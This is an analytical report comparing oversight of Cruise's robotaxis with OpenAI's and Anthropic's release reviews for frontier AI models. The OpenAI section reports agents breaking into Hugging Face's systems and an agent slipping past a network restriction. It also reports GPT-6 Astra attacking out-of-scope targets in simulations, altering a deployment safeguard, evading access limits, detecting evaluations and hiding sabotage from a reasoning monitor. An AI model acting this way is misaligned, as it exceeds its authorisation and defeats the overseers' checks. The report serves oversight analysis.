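Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise released in January 2024, found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders or staff had intended to mislead regulators, according to CBT News. But it called Cruise's reliance on the video "fundamentally flawed", because Cruise could not assume that a video alone would give regulators all the information they needed.

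That conclusion does not contradict the DMV's, because its disclosure ground for the suspension did not depend on intent. The firm was also working for the companies it was investigating, although it criticised them heavily.

Dan Luu, who published an abridged version of the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large tech companies. If he is right, regulators should expect companies new to safety-critical work to volunteer too little information, and should specify what a crash briefing must include.

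Other agencies also penalized Cruise over its reporting. Cruise (2024) told the CPUC that it had offered a settlement on 5 January and that a judge had ordered it to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request for approval. The commission approved a $112,500 penalty in June 2024. That September, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's crash reports had omitted the dragging.

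Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false written report to NHTSA to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent was about the briefings, not the written report.

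These three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, all for failing to inform regulators. That doesn't prove that the agencies considered the dragging less serious, because violations of reporting rules are fairly easy to identify, whereas no rule stated exactly what a driverless car should do with a person underneath it.

The fines were small compared with the harm to the business. Cruise withdrew its cars across the United States, and General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise addressed the technical fault more quickly, recalling 950 cars to change their software within about five weeks of the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

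### Restrictions and reports under the 2026 rules

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents targeted restrictions as one of the main enforcement tools in the revised rules. When a full suspension isn't necessary, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, operating area and hours, or require a person on board. It can impose these restrictions immediately if a hazard is imminent. A restriction turns full approval into conditional approval until the company shows it has addressed the problem.

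Restrictions suit safety faults better than disclosure failures. After a crash like Cruise's, the DMV could require a safety driver in every car, which would directly address the dangerous manoeuvre. But if a company hides information and the DMV halves its fleet, officials still can't properly assess the remaining cars.

The revision also expanded reporting:

| Event | When a company must report it |
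|---|---|
| Collision | By the federal crash-reporting deadlines |
| A person takes over because the driving system has failed | Monthly in testing with a safety driver, quarterly after deployment |
| A driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane and needs someone to move it | Monthly in driverless testing, quarterly after deployment |
| Police issue a notice that a deployed car has broken a traffic law | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority |

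The monthly reports on failures and stuck cars became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's *USA*, a testing company's summary of the rules, gives the effective date as 28 April 2026, so the requirement began on 26 August. The first quarterly reports were due on 30 September. Police have been able to issue the notices since 1 July.

Reports of system failures replace the older "disengagement" reports, which covered occasions when a car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that stakeholders wanted to avoid excessive reporting of routine deactivations unrelated to safety. The new figures may be more useful, but companies now have more room for judgment. If a safety driver takes over because the car makes a poor decision, the company has to decide whether that counts as a system failure.

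When the DMV learns of a crash, it can now demand videos, a list of similar incidents, the software version and an account of the causes. It can make a preliminary request based on a credible report from another agency or the public. The company must make a "good faith effort" to answer within a reasonable time, and the DMV can set a shorter deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard.

Each car must record its sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep the recording for three years. A recorder that met only this minimum might not have captured the dragging that Cruise left out, because it happened after the collision. The DMV can still request later footage, but the rule does not guarantee that any exists.

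The standard for lifting a testing permit suspension also appears weaker. Under the earlier text in the California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit*, testing could not resume until the DMV verified that the company had corrected the deficiencies. The 2026 text requires the company to stop testing only until it "has described how the deficiencies" have been addressed. For deployment permits, the DMV must still be satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies. The DMV may apply the same standard to testing in practice, but a company could argue that it only has to submit a description.

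### An independent decision with the company's data

The DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars without the company's consent, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed the suspension. An official inside Cruise making the same decision would have had to consider the company's investors and launch plans. But the DMV's independence did not help it find out what had happened in the crash, which it first saw in a video that Cruise had chosen and played.

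The department discovered the omission because another agency knew about the dragging. An outside regulator therefore needs at least one source of evidence that the developer doesn't control. For driverless cars, that could be police officers, firefighters, witnesses or other regulators. The sources must also be independent of one another, since two agencies that rely on the same company video will both miss whatever it leaves out.

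The new police notices provide only part of that independence. If an officer observes a violation without stopping the car, the officer must send copies of the notice to the DMV and the company. If an officer stops the car, the officer leaves the notice in it or gives it to a company representative, and the company must forward it to the DMV. The rules do not require the officer to send the DMV a copy after a stop, so the DMV may depend on a company to report a violation that the company wants to hide.

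Severe penalties for concealment can make up for some of this dependence, but only if honest companies fare better. A company that expects to lose its permit whether it reports a dangerous manoeuvre or is caught hiding one has a reason to stay silent. The DMV could encourage reporting by using its new restrictions to limit the operations of companies that report a fault promptly, and suspending those that conceal one. The 2026 rules allow this approach but don't guarantee it, so a company deciding what to show officials after a crash still can't know how much candour will help it.

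## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reviews its own AI models, and its chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision to release them. Driverless car companies in California, by contrast, need a regulator's permit. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Later that month, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

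### How OpenAI rates a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for these reviews. It covers only risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For cybersecurity, they are:

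| Level | What the model can do | What the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice | Strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
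| Critical | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, then sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release |

The requirements vary by capability. A model rated High for self-improvement needs only the stronger security.

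OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and can ask for more. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also examines a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well those protections work and the risk that remains.

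The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, any one of three senior officials can withhold approval.

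The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no numerical pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critical commentary, found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The framework's examples of safeguards are only illustrative and cover the High level but not the Critical level.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI doesn't cite this clause in its announcements about Astra.

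### From a possible Critical rating to a confirmed one

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident changed how OpenAI developed it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which runs could resume.

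On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of evaluations, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls, including isolated test environments and restricted network access, but let compliant work continue.

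On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the Critical rating on 1 September. The company said its safeguards were by then sufficient for release.

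This order of events makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. The framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never announced a halt to all work on Astra, and it formally rated the model Critical only after strengthening the safeguards. Before then, it could rely on a looser rule that requires additional safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical. A company that decides when to issue the rating can delay it until it is ready to comply with the halt rule.

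OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, the company still described the update as future work, and appears not to have published one before rating Astra. *Path to Astra* does require Critical safeguards to robustly prevent malicious users from developing certain attacks, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. An auditor could compare the safeguards with those aims, but would have no published figure for "robustly" or "rapidly".

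Still, OpenAI slowed its work because of a possibility, which a rule requiring proof would not have made it do. It has also kept a halt rule in its published text, while Anthropic has replaced a pause commitment with risk reports.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

Astra earned a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

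OpenAI's experts also told Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it advice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main public record of the model's safety tests, reports that Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours. It broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours, but the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version.

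Irregular, a security company that tested Astra independently, found a large improvement but a less clear case for the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% to 63%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

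The first route to a Critical rating requires success against "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone could argue from Irregular's results that Astra didn't meet that requirement. OpenAI gave the higher rating anyway, even though this put the company at some disadvantage. It doesn't seem to have underrated Astra's cyber risk, which is one way a company's review of its own model can fail.

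### A conditional approval

OpenAI released a general version of Astra that refuses many advanced cyber requests, and limited the advanced functions to a group of testers. It planned to offer some of these functions more widely through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems. In the terms used for other reviews, this was a conditional approval that limited both users and functions.

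The general version completed 2.4% of tests that asked for a demonstration attack on a flaw, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The model therefore still has the ability, and the public's protection depends on refusals, automatic filters and OpenAI's choice of trusted users. An attacker could use a stolen account to get the access meant for trusted users, a danger that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

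OpenAI also tested the refusals with jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In normal use, the filters might have caught some of the rest. Stricter safeguards also stop some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards could interrupt even tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

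Another safeguard is a monitoring system meant to detect when Astra exceeds its instructions with no malicious user involved. It reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces while working, and can pause or end a task. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of checking each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It does not cover one developer interface, and it can't automatically pause some requests made through another.

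OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged on the day of release that Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, researchers told Astra to give wrong answers deliberately and hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that saw the model's actions did much better in some other tests. For instance, when researchers told Astra to attack a forbidden target, a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected every successful attack.

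OpenAI answers that monitoring is a second line of defence and that Astra is better behaved to begin with. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by its own staff, the company's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, the model changed a safeguard that blocked unreviewed software from going live, after a user had asked for an emergency change.

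OpenAI relied on Astra's good behaviour to make up for weaker monitoring, a defence that works only if the behaviour tests are reliable. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned, or that it was misaligned.

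### The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced that a pre-release version of Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems depend on.

In UK government tests, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked the models to attack the targets. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the figures don't show how often the released product would do this.

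The test gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, along with internet access that seemed to have been enabled by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models generating the tool and website responses, so no real system was at risk.

The system card, published with the release on 3 September, gives other results from the institute's evaluation. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer instruction made the behaviour about thirty times rarer, though these rates are not the same measurement as the 29.2%. Astra often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

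OpenAI had tested for a similar fault by giving the models very hard cyber tasks and placing a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in about 55% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. Astra therefore did better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test of unstated limits but worse in the institute's.

Perhaps Astra had learned to avoid some kinds of forbidden target but not others, or perhaps it treated the simulations differently because it suspected they weren't real. The institute noted that its result would be much weaker evidence if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation. But the same doubt applies to OpenAI's result, since a model that suspects it is being tested might also behave unusually well. Models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before real incidents, so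 a model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could still attack a real target.

The institute had run a separate exercise with a live internet connection, in which the agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI said two of the 19 events identified in that exercise involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the others involved another company's models. Astra's results came from the fully simulated test.

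### GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the report, including the finding that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The change log of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra runs to 29 September but has no entry for GPT-6.1. The account of the failed tests therefore comes from press reports, and no published results allow a comparison of the two models.

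OpenAI had justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly by saying, in *Path to Astra*, that the model was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised scope. If the press reports are right, GPT-6.1 failed on this same point.

GPT-6 Astra still tried to get round a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs in one set of simulated office tasks, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI described these situations as mostly low-stakes and presented the result as an improvement on the earlier model, but that comparison does not show what failure rate OpenAI would accept. OpenAI might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra, because its failures were more serious, or because OpenAI had raised its standard after the incidents of the summer.

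"Shelved" also leaves the outcome of the review unclear. OpenAI might never release the model, or it might release it after more training, which would make the decision a return for more evidence. The reported decision does show that the company was willing to hold back a finished product because of how it behaved in tests.

The report came days after a wider pause. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where inference means running a model. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that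 additional safeguards were in place.

### What stopped the work

A capability rating, a missing safeguard and observed conduct each played a part in OpenAI's decisions:

| Decision | What OpenAI held back | Main reason | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Conduct in the Hugging Face attack | Case-by-case clearance under new controls |
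| 7 August | Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical capability and missing safeguards | Compliance with the standard |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | Missing safeguards and too little evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 3 September | Astra's advanced cyber functions, for most users | Critical capability | Entry to a programme for vetted users |
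| September pause | Other training and tool use by the most capable models | Conduct of agents | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The October release | Conduct in internal tests, according to the press | Not published |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, after judging that the model's safeguards met the higher standard that rating required. A missing safeguard is the easiest deficiency to fix, since engineers can isolate a network or add a monitor without changing the model.

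Bad conduct is harder to fix because it may require retraining, and it is difficult to prove that the retraining worked. The framework sets no capability threshold for bad conduct. The review covers it through the Safeguards Report, where OpenAI may rely on claims that a model follows instructions and avoids harmful actions. If tests disprove those claims, OpenAI loses one of its main safeguards. The reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 fits this reasoning, even if no written rule required it.

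The same reasoning makes it harder to justify the decision on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI knew at release that the model attacked outside targets in some simulations, because the system card published that day included the institute's early results. It could weigh those results against the filters, the monitoring and its own more favourable tests. The published summary doesn't explain how much weight OpenAI gave each, or what rate of attacks it would have considered too high.

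### Safety cases before training continues

The pauses in July and September followed incidents. In September, OpenAI proposed intervening earlier, by requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as arguments about deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. For a training run, the context is the company's own computers, and the danger is what the model might do before anyone outside the company has used it. If staff could not make the argument, the run would stop even if no accident had happened.

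Under its August monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. The safety case would have to show that the agent couldn't do serious harm in that time, probably because it couldn't reach the internet. The incident of 20 September would count against the claim that it couldn't reach the internet, since an agent got past a network restriction that day.

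The argument would also need updating as the model changed. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, so a monitor that could follow the model's reasoning at the start of a run might be much less useful a few weeks later. Unless the rule required new reviews at fixed points, staff could continue a run based on an argument about an earlier, weaker version of the model.

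More monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its new system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. A team under pressure to finish a model would have a reason to argue for less monitoring, and a safety case would at least require the team to write that argument down.

OpenAI already covers much of this content in its Safeguards Reports, which connect each danger to a protection and estimate the remaining risk. The larger change would be to require the argument while the model is still in training. But if the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership judged these cases under the existing procedure, the people who had approved the training plan could also decide that the case for continuing it was good enough.

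### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can test the released model to see whether it refuses cyber requests as OpenAI claims. Irregular, Apollo and the UK institute also tested it before release. Anyone can compare the company's statements with one another. For example, the *Safety overview* says the new monitoring covers all tool use in the external release, while the longer system card excludes one interface.

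The decision itself is much harder to check. The system card summarizes the Safeguards Report and leaves out details that could help attackers. OpenAI says the full report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. That statement doesn't name the person who made the final decision or mention any dissent. The framework lets employees, but not the public, request a summary of the recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information.

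Outside testers also had limited access. The UK institute could not finish testing how well monitors would detect Astra's misbehaviour when it worked as an agent. The institute found capabilities that could help the model evade monitoring but made no claim about whether the model would succeed. An auditor should know how much of this the advisory group had seen before making its recommendation.

The system card's change log helps with that question because it dates later corrections. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The log doesn't show whether the people who approved the release had received the same warning.

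Training pauses leave even less for outsiders to examine, because the work happens on private computers. The reports on the Hugging Face attack show what outside access could add. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published theirs on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them.

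Those findings support OpenAI's reasons for tightening its research systems. They don't confirm that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, because Astra was not part of the attack. They also can't confirm OpenAI's claim, based on its own retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

Legal disclosure rules may not fill this gap. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The framework applies OpenAI's risk process to models the company has deployed externally and to some internal uses where a model might get round oversight. A model still in training, such as one in the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, could fall outside both categories until staff begin to use it.

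## Anthropic's change from a pause commitment to risk reports

Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a duty to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Its policy now requires a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. OpenAI still has a written rule that can halt development of its most dangerous models.

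In November, Anthropic determined that it had reached its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the current policy, that finding does not by itself stop any work.

### The original commitment

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

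The policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds, as OpenAI's framework does. For example, a model that could help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic would have to hold the model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels".

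Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before it dropped the promise. In October 2024, it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and instead required a broader argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level ahead of time.

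The thresholds also became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### What version 3 requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company has revised it four times since. The latest published version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July.

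Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns models that could sabotage an organisation that relies on them, and one concerns automated research. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, but it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. The two can differ widely. For models that could help design new biological weapons, the industry standard would probably require security against well-funded attackers, while Anthropic itself plans to apply its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

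The company must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its own progress. In April, it reported that it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects.

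Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company explains what harm its released models and riskiest internal models could do, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the models.

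The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, normally see the report only after that decision. They must approve it themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The American military's safety standard requires a more senior signature for a more dangerous system. Anthropic's requirement depends instead on the type of argument, so a very dangerous model might not need approval from the board and the Trust if the company relied on other reasons.

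Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers receive an almost complete copy of the report within a week of the board receiving it, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review can therefore arrive after the executives have made the decision.

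### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic must do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a model past the automated-research threshold, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
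| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These rules do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and the policy commits it to "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. But if the company considered a pause and carried on, an auditor could not call that a breach.

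Anthropic says it made the change because a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't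 follow, but says the overall effect depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

The earlier warning weakens both the complaint about broken promises and the case for the rewrite. If Anthropic could already change the rule when a competitor forced it to, it could have waited until that happened, and outsiders would have seen a dated change with a specific reason. Under version 3, Anthropic can continue in a race without changing any rule, so outsiders may have no such change to notice.

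### The Claude Opus 5.5 determination

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model applies the policy's thresholds one by one. Some of the findings are much easier for an outsider to test than others:

| Finding | Anthropic's reason | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | It applies the same biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Whether the released model refuses such requests |
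| The model does not reach the threshold for new weapons of this kind (CB-2) | It differs only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shares several disqualifying weaknesses | Whether the published results support the conclusion, but not what the model can do without safeguards |
| AI has not doubled the pace of AI development | The model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and internal measures show no sustained doubling | The scores of released models, but not of unreleased ones |
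| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | The August Risk Report contains the argument | The reasoning and the released model's behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's internal controls |

The CB-1 finding is the safest to accept without proof, because if Anthropic is wrong, it has put strong safeguards on a model that did not need them. An error in the CB-2 finding would be more serious, and that finding depends partly on an earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic underestimated that model, it may have underestimated Opus 5.5 as well.

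Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In July, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5. On 1 September, it raised the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, it rated the risk "low" again for Opus 5.5, one step worse than for Opus 5.

The new model does not seem to behave worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best score of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. The rating may have stayed at "low" because the incidents made Anthropic less confident in its tests and controls. The policy does not define "low" or "very low", and no safeguard depends on the difference.

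Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its misalignment rating with eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. An outsider can look for gaps between the claims. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make some of the evidence less reliable. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a weak check because the assessment is about Claude models.

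### Measuring the pace of AI research

The finding on research is the hardest to check, partly because of how the policy defines the threshold. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

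Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If Anthropic triples its computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is a factor of nine. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be nine times nine, or 81, because each year's progress multiplies the last. Doubling every researcher's output might not double the rate of progress, since research can run into other limits.

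Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July. The July revision made clear that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. That fits the purpose of detecting self-reinforcing progress. But a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it should expect outsiders to ask whether the old wording would have led to a different conclusion.

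The card for Opus 5.5 cites outside testing as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. It did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, went much deeper, drawing on interviews with staff and data about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the models' benchmark scores had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

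The wording of the test matters when the estimate is this close to two. Suppose progress ran at 2.2 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the rate to 1.96 times the old one. This could meet the policy's test, because AI needs to explain only a substantial part of the doubling. But someone looking for an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", the phrase in the Opus 5.5 card, might conclude that the acceleration was slightly too small.

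METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while figures in the private version implied 1.97. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold since then. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the private evidence.

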